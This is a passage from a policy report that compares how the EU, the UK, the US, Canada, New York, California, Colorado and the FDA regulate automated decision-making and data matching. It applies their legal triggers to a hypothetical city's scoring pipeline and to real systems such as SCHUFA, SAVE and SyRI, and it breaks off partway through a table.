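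The CJEU's judgment is a rare binding answer to splitting, and it applies whether or not the designer meant to avoid the law. Its result for scoring is much the same as that of the European Commission's draft rule on split architectures for AI systems, but it places the duty differently. The Commission would treat the combination as one system, which must then have a provider, whereas the CJEU leaves the two firms separate and makes the scorer responsible for its own part. Bird & Bird's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* explains that the credit agency, and not just the lender, must comply with Article 22.

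Technique does not matter either. One of Poretschkin's two scorecards was probably an AI system and the other possibly was not, but both would be automated decisions if a bank relied on them heavily. A card whose points an analyst chose by intuition is a slightly harder case, because the ruling concerns a "probability value" and intuitive points are not a probability. But profiling does not depend on technique, so a court would probably treat this card the same way.

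### Where Article 22 stops

The main limit on Article 22 is the word "solely", because a decision falls outside the article if a person really makes it. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note by an English barristers' chambers, says this qualification has long caused concern. EU data-protection authorities have advised that the person making the decision must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant information, so merely signing off every case is not enough.

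It can be hard to tell whether a person really makes a decision or just follows a score. If a bank's staff refuse 97% of applicants who score below a cut-off, they may be relying heavily on the score, or they may be reading every file carefully and refusing most of these people anyway. A better test is to compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off, whose files should hardly differ. If staff refuse 15% of those just above it and 97% of those just below, the score accounts for nearly all of the difference. A regulator could run this test on the bank's records without seeing the scoring formula, but an individual applicant could not.

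Article 22 also makes exceptions for solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. The ruling therefore did not ban credit scoring. The National Law Review reports that the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a lawyer's summary, adds that a national exception cannot settle in advance the balance between the lender's interests and the applicant's.

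Northmere's police are outside the GDPR when they investigate or prevent crime. A separate EU directive on police data applies, and its Article 11 bans solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises them and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. Suppose a vendor runs the pipeline on its own servers and sends the police a ranked list each morning, and officers visit the top twenty names without further checks. By the CJEU's reasoning, the vendor's ranking could be the decision, even though officers make the visits. But the judgment interprets Article 22 of the GDPR, so a court would have to extend it to Article 11. The police could also argue that a single doorstep conversation is not a significant effect. That would be much harder to argue for weekly visits or a search of the home.

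The result is clearer if the city's housing office uses the same points to end tenancies, because the GDPR then applies directly and losing a home is plainly a significant effect. The company that calculates the points would need one of the three exceptions, and if it relied on the tenancy contract, it would have to offer the tenant a human review. The tenant would not have to show that any part of the pipeline is AI.

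The linkage software remains a problem because a firm that supplies only links does not score anyone, even though a false link can add three points to a tenant's score for somebody else's arrears. The CJEU's reasoning might extend to that firm, since its output is also a probability on which others rely heavily. But the ruling concerned a score about a person's ability to pay, and a link is a claim about identity. The tenant could use the separate GDPR right to have inaccurate data corrected, but would first have to discover the error.

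A later CJEU ruling makes that somewhat easier. In February 2025, in a case about a mobile-phone contract in Austria, the court held that people subject to an automated decision are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm actually applied to their data. A good explanation would tell the tenant that the decision took arrears into account, and the tenant would know they had none.

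### Proposals to weaken Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, in a separate bill from the one that delayed the AI Act. The proposal would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which firms may make them. It would also specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. A lender relying on the contract exception would then no longer have to answer the objection that its staff could assess the application. The proposal would not change what counts as a decision, so a credit agency would still have to comply, but it could qualify for an exception more easily.

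The United Kingdom, which kept its own copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already gone further. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that generally allow significant automated decisions, except those based on sensitive data such as health records. Firms must tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and requires firms to consider how far profiling determined the result. This definition would help a Northmere tenant show that a clerk who approves every listed name is not really deciding. But the tenant would then usually get a right to a review, whereas the old Article 22 started by prohibiting such decisions.

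### The US rules on computer matching

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 is the US statute that comes closest to regulating data fusion itself. It amended the Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed after proposals for a national data centre combining many agencies' files alarmed the public.

The 1988 Act applies to a "matching program", which is one of two kinds of computerised comparison. The first compares federal records with each other, or with state or local ones, to check whether people are eligible for federal benefits, comply with the conditions, or owe money under a benefit programme. The second compares federal personnel or payroll records. Either kind is covered whatever method the software uses, whether it compares Social Security numbers or calculates Fellegi and Sunter's probabilities.

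An agency that shares records for such a match must have a written agreement with the recipient that sets out the legal authority, the purpose, the expected results and procedures for checking accuracy. The agreement lasts up to eighteen months and can be extended by one year. Each agency's Data Integrity Board, made up of senior officials, must approve it, and the agency must publish a notice in advance.

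The most useful protection for individuals is that an agency may not cut or stop someone's benefits because of a match until it has independently verified the information, told the person what it found and given them time to respond. For income, verification includes establishing the period in which the person actually had the money, information that Robodebt's annual averages left out. The board can waive verification for some kinds of information if it has high confidence in the data.

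The Act exempts several kinds of match, including statistical ones without personal identifiers, foreign counterintelligence checks, and some tax matches. A criminal law-enforcement agency is also exempt when it gathers evidence against named people after opening a specific investigation. For Northmere, we again assume that a federal agency runs the pipeline and that the registers are federal.

| Why the agency joins the registers | Matching programme? |
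|---|---|
| To find tenants who wrongly claim federal housing benefit | Yes, so it needs an agreement, verification and notice |
| To find people who may keep illegal guns | No, because the purpose has nothing to do with benefits |
| To gather evidence against a named suspect | No, and the law-enforcement exemption would apply anyway |
| To count arrests and arrears by district, without names | No, because statistical matches are exempt |

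The trigger therefore depends on how the joined data is used, but it covers only a narrow use. An agency must verify the results of a join before it stops a payment, but not before it uses the same join, with the same errors, to send officers to somebody's home. In 1988, Congress mainly had benefit fraud in mind.

The general provisions of the Privacy Act would still apply to the gun search. An agency may not disclose a person's record to another agency without consent unless an exception applies. The most common exception is a "routine use", which the agency must publish in advance and which must be compatible with the purpose for which it collected the record. Police can also obtain records through a written request that specifies the particular portion they want, but a request for a register of a million residents would be unlikely to qualify. The federal version of Northmere would therefore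 probably need a published notice, an opportunity for public comment and a convincing argument that searching for guns is compatible with collecting rent. But the Privacy Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, and it does not bind a city police force that joins its own city's files.

### SAVE and the merged federal databases

The most direct test of the Privacy Act's protection against merged databases came in 2026 and concerned SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a federal system that agencies have used since 1986 to check the immigration status of people who apply for benefits. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security to help states check the citizenship of voters, and in May the department launched a rebuilt SAVE. The system could now search Social Security records, which include citizens born in the United States, and accept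 long lists of people at once.

In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes how SAVE works. A state official uploads a spreadsheet of names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. SAVE sends these to the Social Security Administration, which returns whether the number, name and birth date match, together with a code for citizenship. If the code suggests that the person is not a citizen and an immigration number is available, SAVE searches other federal systems, and a person reviews the responses. Otherwise, SAVE reports that the voter is a citizen or has died, or asks for more information. The process consists of record linkage and a lookup, and nothing in this description requires a trained model.

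Most of the known errors come from old data. People who become citizens do not have to tell the Social Security Administration until they next ask for a card or a benefit, so its files can still list them as foreign. In Travis County, Texas, an investigation found that 25% of the people whom SAVE had matched as non-citizens had already proved their citizenship, and Texas did not dispute this. The true error share may be higher, because some of the others may be citizens who had not yet given the county proof. Swenson and Hussein (2026) report in *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship* that at least 25 states had run at least 67 million voter registrations through SAVE.

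The League of Women Voters, its local branches and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued. On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled for them and set aside the rebuilt system. She found that it violated the Privacy Act and a ban on disclosing Social Security numbers, and that the department had launched it without the required public notice. Internal documents from summer 2025 showed that department staff considered the change "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act.

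The states and the department made an argument much like SCHUFA's. Texas pointed out that it cancels nobody's registration on the basis of a SAVE response alone, and the department blamed any harm on the states. The judge replied that the department could not avoid responsibility, because it is predictable how a state will react when told that a voter may not be a citizen. Her point was about the right to sue, a narrower question than the one the CJEU decided, but she too did not let the party that supplies a result shift responsibility to the party that acts on it.

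The case did not settle what the 1988 Act requires. The League of Women Voters (2026) argued in a brief that EPIC could sue over the matching rules, but the judge found enough other violations and left that claim undecided. The claim looks weak for voter checks under the statutory definition, since a vote is not a federal benefit. It looks stronger when an agency uses the rebuilt SAVE for its original purpose, checking people who apply for benefits.

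The 1988 Act also provides that nothing in it authorises a "national data bank that combines, merges, or links information on individuals" from other agencies' systems, a clause the judge cited as part of the background. The clause prevents agencies from citing the 1988 Act as permission for such a data bank, but it does not prohibit one. Congress can grant permission in another statute, and the government argued that it had.

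The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) refused on 8 July to suspend its ruling during the appeal. The federal appeals court in Washington also refused in September, by two votes to one, according to Democracy Docket's *appeals court rejects bid to revive DHS voter purge database*. On 25 September the Supreme Court voted six to three to let SAVE run while the case continues, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*.

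The U.S. Supreme Court based its decision in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) on a 1996 immigration law. Under that law, nobody may restrict a government body from exchanging information about citizenship or immigration status with the immigration authorities, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. The majority reasoned that officials would otherwise have to break either this law or the Privacy Act, and that Congress is unlikely to have wanted that. The 1996 law also requires the department to answer states that ask about a person's status. Justice Jackson objected in dissent that the law forbids officials and agencies from restricting such exchanges, but here the restriction comes from other statutes. The majority called that distinction illusory, because an official who withholds data always has to invoke some law.

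The order is provisional, and it accepts that the plaintiffs probably have the right to sue. Its reasoning also depends on the subject of the data. Rent arrears are not information about anyone's citizenship, so the 1996 law would not help a federal Northmere obtain them. But the order shows how a later statute can override the Privacy Act's limits on joining files without amending the Act.

Opponents of other federal data projects have met similar obstacles. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team, see Social Security records while a Privacy Act case continued. In early 2026 the appeals court in Washington ruled on an agreement for the tax authority to share data with immigration officials. According to the District Court's summary of that ruling, opponents cannot challenge an agreement that only explains how agencies will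 carry out a disclosure clearly authorised by statute, because it is not a final decision. Agencies may therefore be able to join their files one agreement at a time without court review, provided that a statute covers each exchange.

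## How definitions based on function work in practice

Canada's federal government, New York City, California and Colorado have each tried to regulate software based on whether it helps decide what happens to people. Most of these rules would apply to some software with no AI in it. They could cover something like Northmere's hand-written points rule, but somebody has to notice that a rule applies, usually the organisation that would have to do the extra work. Outsiders have counted the results in Canada and New York. California's rules on automated decisions and Colorado's new law apply only from January 2027. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software one function at a time but, unlike the others, reviews many products before anyone can sell them.

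### Canada's directive on automated decisions

Canada's Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issued its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text covers "any system, tool, or statistical model" that an institution uses to make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. An administrative decision is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests.

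The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated June 2025, breaks this down into five conditions. A system is in scope if:

- a federal department uses it (about 97 institutions count)
- the department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly changed it since
- it makes or supports an administrative decision at any point in the process
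- it replaces or assists human judgement
- it affects real cases, even in a small pilot

A system stays in scope even if an officer makes the final decision. The guide's examples include presenting information from several sources to an officer through data matching or fuzzy matching. Fuzzy matching tolerates small differences between records, as Northmere's linkage software does. The list of administrative decisions also includes launching an investigation into somebody's conduct. If a Canadian federal department ran Northmere's pipeline, both the linkage and the points rule would therefore probably be in scope, with or without the language model. The department's best argument against this would be that a gun suspect is not a "client", although the guide defines clients simply as individuals or businesses.

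Canada also treats hand-written rules in nearly the opposite way from the EU. The AI Act's definition tends to exclude software whose rules come from a person's judgement, while the Canadian guide covers such software because an officer who follows its output is relying on somebody else's discretion. The guide excludes plain calculation and rules that legislation already fixes, such as a minimum age of 18.

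The directive's exclusions matter for data fusion. The Canada Revenue Agency, which matches tax records on a very large scale, is outside the directive because of its founding statute. The directive also excludes national security systems and the armed forces, though not the Department of National Defence.

A department whose system is in scope must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using the system, and publish the results. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions. The answers place the system at one of four levels. A level I system needs no outside review and can make decisions without human involvement, while a level IV system needs at least two expert reviewers, a final decision by a human and approval from the Treasury Board.

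### Two Canadian immigration tools

The trigger works on software without AI when the department accepts that it applies. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) (2023) published an assessment of a tool that sorts applications by complexity, using only rules written by staff and no machine learning. Officers still decide every case and are trained not to let the sorting influence them. Under most of the AI rules covered so far, this tool would have left no public record.

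Chinook is a program built on Microsoft Excel that gives visa officers a single view of information from the immigration department's main case system. The immigration minister described it to a parliamentary committee as a spreadsheet showing what officers would otherwise find in a paper file or "eight different windows on a computer", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The department began an impact assessment after the committee recommended one. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2023), a briefing from that time, gave that autumn as the expected completion date.

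In a later briefing under the same title, IRCC (2024) stressed that Chinook uses no AI, which is irrelevant under the directive. A better defence is that Chinook only rearranges what officers could already see, but it can also display indicators that alert officers to trends, and these are harder to describe as layout. The directive's wording was broad enough for the committee to ask whether it covered Chinook, but it did not require the department to raise the question first.

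### Published assessments against systems in use

In early 2021, departments had published one assessment (Borthwick, 2021, *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*). There were 18 by April 2024 and 22 by August 2024 (World Privacy Forum, 2024).

Joanna Redden of Western University spent two years compiling a list of automated tools from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests. The list had reached 303 tools by April 2024, when CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* compared the two figures. The Treasury Board said that the directive covers only uses with a direct impact on individuals or businesses, and that many of the tools are used for other things.

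The explanation is partly right, so 18 out of 303 is not a compliance rate. Redden's list includes software that tracks invasive plants and a voice assistant for warships, and about 5% of the tools did not belong to federal agencies. Some were no longer in use, and others may have been older than the directive. But the list also includes a tool that sorts visa applications and one that flags suspicious bankruptcy filings. People outside government could not easily have told which of the 303 tools needed an assessment, because the documents often left out what data a tool used or whether it was still running.

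The federal government published its own list, the AI Register, in November 2025. It covers early experiments as well as working systems (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that they covered 42 of more than 200 federal organisations. About 88 of the systems (21.4%) used personal information, and another 24.4% did not specify their data. The 22 assessments from 2024 would be roughly enough if only a quarter of those 88 systems supported decisions about individuals, but dozens would be missing if most did.

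One system on the register, the Canada Border Services Agency's Fuzzy Search/SSAName3, closely resembles Northmere's linkage software. It helps flag high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 personal data banks, more than any other system listed. Its entry describes records that are "properly indexed, identified, scored, and ranked". If officers see those results when deciding about a traveller, the guide's example of fuzzy matching seems to fit exactly, unless the tool is older than April 2020 or counts as a national security system.

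The register cannot settle such questions, partly because it lists only AI, so a tool like Chinook could need an assessment and never appear there. Das and colleagues add that the entries contain little information about how much discretion officers keep, which a function-based trigger depends on. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, suggested linking each entry to its impact assessment, and noted that assessments are meant to be on the government's open-data portal "and some are". Links would at least show which assessments are missing. The government has promised a second version of the register by the end of 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

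The directive has also changed. Officials planned to publish the results of its fourth review in late spring 2025, according to *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* on GCcollab, a wiki for public servants. *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on Canadian AI compliance, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems. Departments must now approve their published assessments as well as review and update them, but they still decide whether a system needs one. In *Q-1772* (2023), a reply to Parliament, the immigration department (IRCC) reported that nobody had found it in breach of the directive and that it had a perfect compliance score in a government-wide review. It had also published more assessments than any other department. Chinook's assessment had only just come due that autumn, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a department has found all its systems.

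### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers automated tools that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary hiring and promotion decisions. To be covered, a tool must produce a simplified output, such as a score, through machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. The city's regulations narrow this to techniques in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs or their weights. A score like Northmere's, with points that an analyst typed in, would therefore fall outside the law.

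The regulations also narrow "substantially assist". FairNow's *What Is the NYC AI Hiring Law?* paraphrases them as requiring that the output be the only criterion, be the most significant one, or override a human decision. If an employer gives an interview 40% of the weight and three separate software tests 20% each, software supplies 60% of the result. But no single test outweighs the interview, so the employer can argue that none of the tests is covered. If one vendor combined the tests into a single score, that score would be the heaviest criterion and the law would apply. Splitting a system into separate tools can therefore avoid even a definition based on function, if officials measure the weight of each output separately.

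An employer with a covered tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, post it publicly and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.35/0.50, or 0.70. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics*, a vendor's page, flags any ratio below 0.80 as a possible problem, but the law sets no pass mark.

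The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for audits and notices, and recorded what a prospective applicant would experience. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Consumer Reports' *New Research* attributes the study to Cornell University, the research institute Data & Society, and Consumer Reports itself.

The study cautions against reading 18 out of 391 as a compliance rate of under 5%. An employer without a posted audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool has too little influence on decisions for the law to apply, or may be breaking the law. The share of covered employers that posted an audit could be anywhere from 4.6%, if the law covered all 391, to 100%, if it covered only those 18. The study's data cannot show where in this range the true figure lies, because each employer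 judges its own coverage and does not have to publish that judgement.

The small number of notices is slightly more informative. The students found no notice from at least five employers that had posted an audit, and an employer that publishes an audit has presumably accepted that the law applies. But the city's rules also let employers send the notice by mail or email instead of posting it.

Auditors for the New York State Comptroller reviewed how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that they called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance reviews. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed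 the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA.

Both sides applied the same law to the same companies, so the difference came from how carefully each looked or how each read the test. The auditors counted potential violations, some of which may have innocent explanations, but their figure suggests that some of the silent companies in the student study were not complying with the law.

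According to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the city had particular trouble when employers disclosed no AI use and posted no audit. Complaints are a poor way to find these employers, because applicants usually learn about a tool from the notice, and an employer that thinks it is exempt sends none. DCI Consulting, a firm that sells bias audits, reports in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised changes.

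The city's own software raises a similar problem. City & State New York (2026) reported that a state audit found the city relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report had listed a record number of tools. The increase could reflect better reporting or more tools in use.

### California narrows its test

The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer-privacy law, narrowed the range of technology its rules cover. An earlier draft included technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision by supplying a key factor, so a score that a loan officer relied on heavily would have counted. Under the final text, quoted in Faegre Drinker (2025), the technology must replace human decision-making or "substantially replace" it, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision "without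 human involvement".

Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise the technology is still covered. A business that meets these conditions has no duties under this part of the rules, as the National Law Review points out, however often the reviewer agrees with the software. The US federal "principal basis" test is wider because AI can meet it even when a person makes the decision.

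Much therefore depends on how the reviewer works. Suppose a large landlord scores 400 rental applications a day and one employee checks them all in seven hours, or about a minute each. The landlord can say that the employee is trained, sees the whole file and may overrule any score, but a rejected applicant would say that nobody can analyse a file in a minute. The three conditions set no minimum time, and the landlord owns the records that could settle the argument.

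The agency made the main cut in May 2025, after what Faegre Drinker calls broad criticism. Governor Gavin Newsom had urged the agency to be careful not to stifle the AI industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations After Over a Year in Drafting* (2025) reports that the agency also dropped duties that would have applied to profiling people for behavioural advertising, and removed references to "artificial intelligence" from this part of the rules. Removing those references made the text more neutral about technique but had little effect on coverage, because the definition already depended on computation and personal information.

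From 1 January 2027, businesses that use covered technology for significant decisions must let people see how it was used and, in some contexts, opt out. A separate duty may be more useful for finding systems. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), businesses that must carry out privacy risk assessments have until 1 April 2028 to send the agency a summary and a formal statement that they completed them. The agency will then have a list of the businesses that filed and may notice which ones are missing.

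### Colorado replaces its AI law

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024. It covered AI systems that made a "consequential decision", such as one about a job or a loan, or were a "substantial factor" in one. An AI system's output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. Even a fraud warning that changed one loan decision in a hundred would have met this test. Companies deploying such systems would have needed a risk-management programme and impact assessments.

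The Colorado AI Act never applied to anyone, because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the act was due to start. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. When it passed, a pending lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could still have delayed it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

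Colorado's new law covers "automated decision-making technology" that "materially influences" a consequential decision. Particle's *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules With Decision-Focused Framework* (2026), a news summary, describes the technology as systems that process personal data to produce outputs such as scores, ranks and recommendations. A lender's hand-written points table could fit that description, whereas under the 2024 law the lender could have argued that the table was not AI.

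Colorado's new law probably covers a wider range of techniques than the one it replaced, but it imposes fewer duties. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that companies no longer have to carry out impact assessments. They must instead tell people about the technology, and someone who gets an unfavourable decision can correct wrong data and, in some cases, have a person reconsider the decision. People who see a stranger's arrears in their file because of a false link could therefore object, but this would not produce any record of how often the software makes false links.

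The privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to use such technology. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and must also write detailed rules before it takes effect. A company that privately decides its software has no material influence will send no notice, as in New York.

Industry objected to the 2024 law because of its cost and uncertainty. Byte Back (2026), a privacy-law blog, lists objections to its broad scope, the burden on Colorado businesses and doubts about how to comply. Technology companies warned that firms would avoid the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026). Such warnings are hard to test, especially about a law that never came into force. The complaint about uncertainty is more convincing. "Capable of altering the outcome" describes nearly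 everything that a loan officer reads, so a careful company might have had to assess dozens of minor tools. But "materially influence" is also vague, and companies with borderline tools still have to guess whether they are covered.

### How the FDA treats software functions

The FDA asks what each function of a medical product is for. Its final guidance, *Multiple Function Device Products* (July 2020), defines a function as a distinct purpose of the product. One hospital program can therefore contain a function that the FDA reviews before sale and others that it does not. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibits the FDA from directly regulating software functions that are not medical devices, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Multifunctional Devices* (2020) explains. Hogan Lovells (2018) wrote of the draft that an unregulated function does not become regulated merely because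 it shares a product with a regulated one.

The FDA does, however, consider how unreviewed functions affect the reviewed one. Suppose a hospital program matches incoming patients to their existing records and calculates drug doses. The matching is administrative work and probably not a device function, but the FDA reviews the dose calculator. If the matching function confuses two patients with the same name, the calculator uses the wrong patient's weight, 90 kg instead of 60 kg. At 5 mg per kg, the patient gets 450 mg instead of 300 mg, even though the arithmetic is correct.

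The maker has to identify the "other functions" and then ask whether each could affect the safety or effectiveness of the dose calculator. If an effect could be harmful, the maker should include it in the risk analysis it submits to the FDA, along with any steps taken to control it. If an effect is helpful, the maker can ask the FDA to take it into account. The FDA can also request design documents, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff. The matching function never needs its own approval, but its errors count in assessing the calculator's safety.

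This is neater than the European Commission's draft rule on split architectures, which depends on whether a part is separable. If a rule modeled on the FDA's approach covered Northmere, the regulated function would be scoring residents. The vendor would have to show how false links and misread addresses affect the list, and no one would have to decide whether an address copier is dangerous in itself.

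Splitting a product also works differently under definitions based on function. The consultancy Innolitics, in notes on its copy of *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020), advises developers to keep the other functions "cleanly split" from device functions to reduce regulatory work. Although this advice is meant to avoid regulation, it is mostly harmless, because the split helps the maker only if it stops one function from interfering with another. RAPS notes that such separation can improve risk control, especially for cybersecurity. By contrast, dividing Northmere's software among three vendors would not stop a false link from adding points.

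One limit of this approach is that the maker is the first to judge the impact. Another is that the guidance concerns functions within one product, so if the hospital bought its record-matching software from another company, the maker of the dose calculator might never learn how often that software mixes up patients.

The Cures Act also exempts some clinical decision support, or software that gives doctors recommendations. According to Criterion Edge's *FDA Provides Guidance on the Regulation of Multiple Function Products*, software that analyses or interprets medical data remains under the FDA's oversight. The exemption covers only recommendations to health professionals and excludes software that analyses medical images or signals. Professionals must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it. A table that adds up visible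 risk factors may therefore qualify, but a model should not if doctors cannot check its reasoning.

California's test is whether a person really reviewed the output, which depends on habits inside each business. The FDA's exemption depends more on whether the software makes such a review possible, and an inspector can test that on the product itself. Northmere's officer sees points on a map without the probabilities behind the links, so the pipeline would fail the FDA's condition however careful the officer was.

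### Who would notice a missing filing

| Regime | What software must contribute | Who decides first | Outside check so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Any assistance to an official's judgement | The department | A researcher's list and a parliamentary committee |
| New York City | The only or heaviest criterion, or one that overrides people | The employer | State auditors, who re-examined 32 companies |
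| California, from 2027 | Replaces the human decision | The business | None yet |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Material influence on the decision | The company | None yet |
| FDA | A medical-device purpose, with an exemption for advice that doctors can check | The maker | FDA review before sale, for products that need it |

The history of Chinook suggests that a low threshold does not make organisations come forward. But it does make a missing filing easier to interpret, because each extra condition in a trigger adds an innocent explanation for not filing. If a Canadian department shows officers a list of fuzzy matches and has published no assessment, an outsider who learns of the list can ask why. The department cannot reply, as a New York employer always can, that the list carried too little weight.

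Outsiders must also be able to learn that a system exists. Redden could use access-to-information requests and parliamentary answers because the tools belonged to public bodies, but private employers do not answer such requests. The FDA learns about many products because makers need its permission to sell them, and a hospital can check for that permission before buying. But a maker that decides its software is exempt decision support submits nothing, which leaves the FDA in much the same position as New York's inspectors.

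An inexpensive remedy would be to make organisations also report when they conclude that a rule does not apply to them. Under New York's law, each of the 373 employers without an audit would have to state either that it uses no scoring software in hiring or that it considers the software's role too minor to count. Inspectors could then check the first group against vendors' customer lists and ask the second how much weight they give the scores. The EU already requires something similar for listed AI systems that use the filter, as does OMB for AI that agencies decide is not high-impact, but both requirements apply only to systems already classified as AI.

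Businesses would object to the paperwork, and the New York audit gives some support to their complaint about vagueness. City inspectors found one problem at 32 companies and state auditors found 17 at the same companies, so a small employer can hardly be sure how the rules apply to it. Careless inspection probably explains much of that gap, but a filing rule would still need a clearer test than "substantially assist", and perhaps an exemption for firms that hire only a few people a year. Canada's directive already makes a similar concession by exempting research and experiments to avoid burdening researchers.

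## Component, system and function definitions applied to the same cases

The laws compared so far differ in whom they bind, what they require and when, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in coverage comes from their triggers. Applying bare triggers to the same systems isolates that effect. Five versions account for most of the rules:

- Learned part: at least one component got its method from data, as a language model does, or Splink's estimated match weights.
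- AI system: the assembled pipeline, taken as one thing, meets the definition in Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act.
- Weight: the people who act on the pipeline's final output usually follow it.
- Ranking: the pipeline scores, sorts or flags identified people.
- Joining: the pipeline combines personal data from separate sources.

The table applies the component, system and function definitions to Northmere's gun pipeline and five real systems: SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection instrument; SCHUFA's credit score; ELITE, the US immigration agency's map of deportation targets; the German police's analysis platforms, represented by Hesse's; and the Xinjiang surveillance platform.

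| Case | Learned part | AI system | Weight | Ranking | Joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northmere | Yes: a language model copies addresses | Unclear: the model supplies facts, but people wrote the ranking | Yes: the officer has little else to go on | Yes: sorts residents by points | Yes: police, benefits and housing records |
| SyRI | Unknown: the risk model was secret | Unknown, for the same reason | Probably for opening an investigation, not for stopping a benefit | Yes: risk reports on people | Yes: files from several public bodies |
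| SCHUFA | Probably: lenders commonly fit scores to past loans | Disputed, if the score is a logistic regression | Yes: banks refused nearly everyone with a low score | Yes: scores each applicant | Yes: reports from many companies |
| ELITE | Yes: language models extract addresses | Unclear: depends on how Palantir built the address score | Yes for the map, according to court testimony | Probably: it maps named targets, but the score rates their addresses | Yes: addresses from several agencies |
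| German police platforms | Unproven: Hesse's law allowed one | Unproven | Varies from search to search | Only when officers use the platform to list or rate people | Yes: several police databases |
| Xinjiang platform | Unknown: outsiders could not see the central system | Unknown, for the same reason | Yes: most of those it flagged in one week ended up in detention | Yes: flagged 24,412 people that week | Yes: checkpoints, electricity meters, home visits |

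Only Northmere and ELITE clearly meet the learned-part trigger, in both cases because they use a language model to read addresses, a job that typists could do.

The two triggers about AI are also the hardest for outsiders to check. They never learned how SyRI or the Xinjiang platform's central system analysed data, but they could establish from the text of the SyRI law and from the Xinjiang phone app that both systems combined data.

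The definition based on joining data covers all six systems, but this depends on what "separate" means. The databases on Hesse's platform all belonged to the police, so a rule about data from two organisations would not cover the platform. Germany's purpose-limitation rule avoids this problem because it depends on why an authority collected the data, not on who holds them.

### Harmless systems and the cost of breadth

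In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) calls a legal definition under-inclusive if it misses cases that the law should cover, and over-inclusive if it covers cases that need no regulation. The six systems above test for under-inclusion, and four everyday systems test for over-inclusion.

| System | Learned part | AI system | Weight | Ranking | Joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
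| A shop's list of overdue invoices, longest overdue first | No | No | Yes: staff phone customers in that order | Yes: sorts named customers | No: one ledger |
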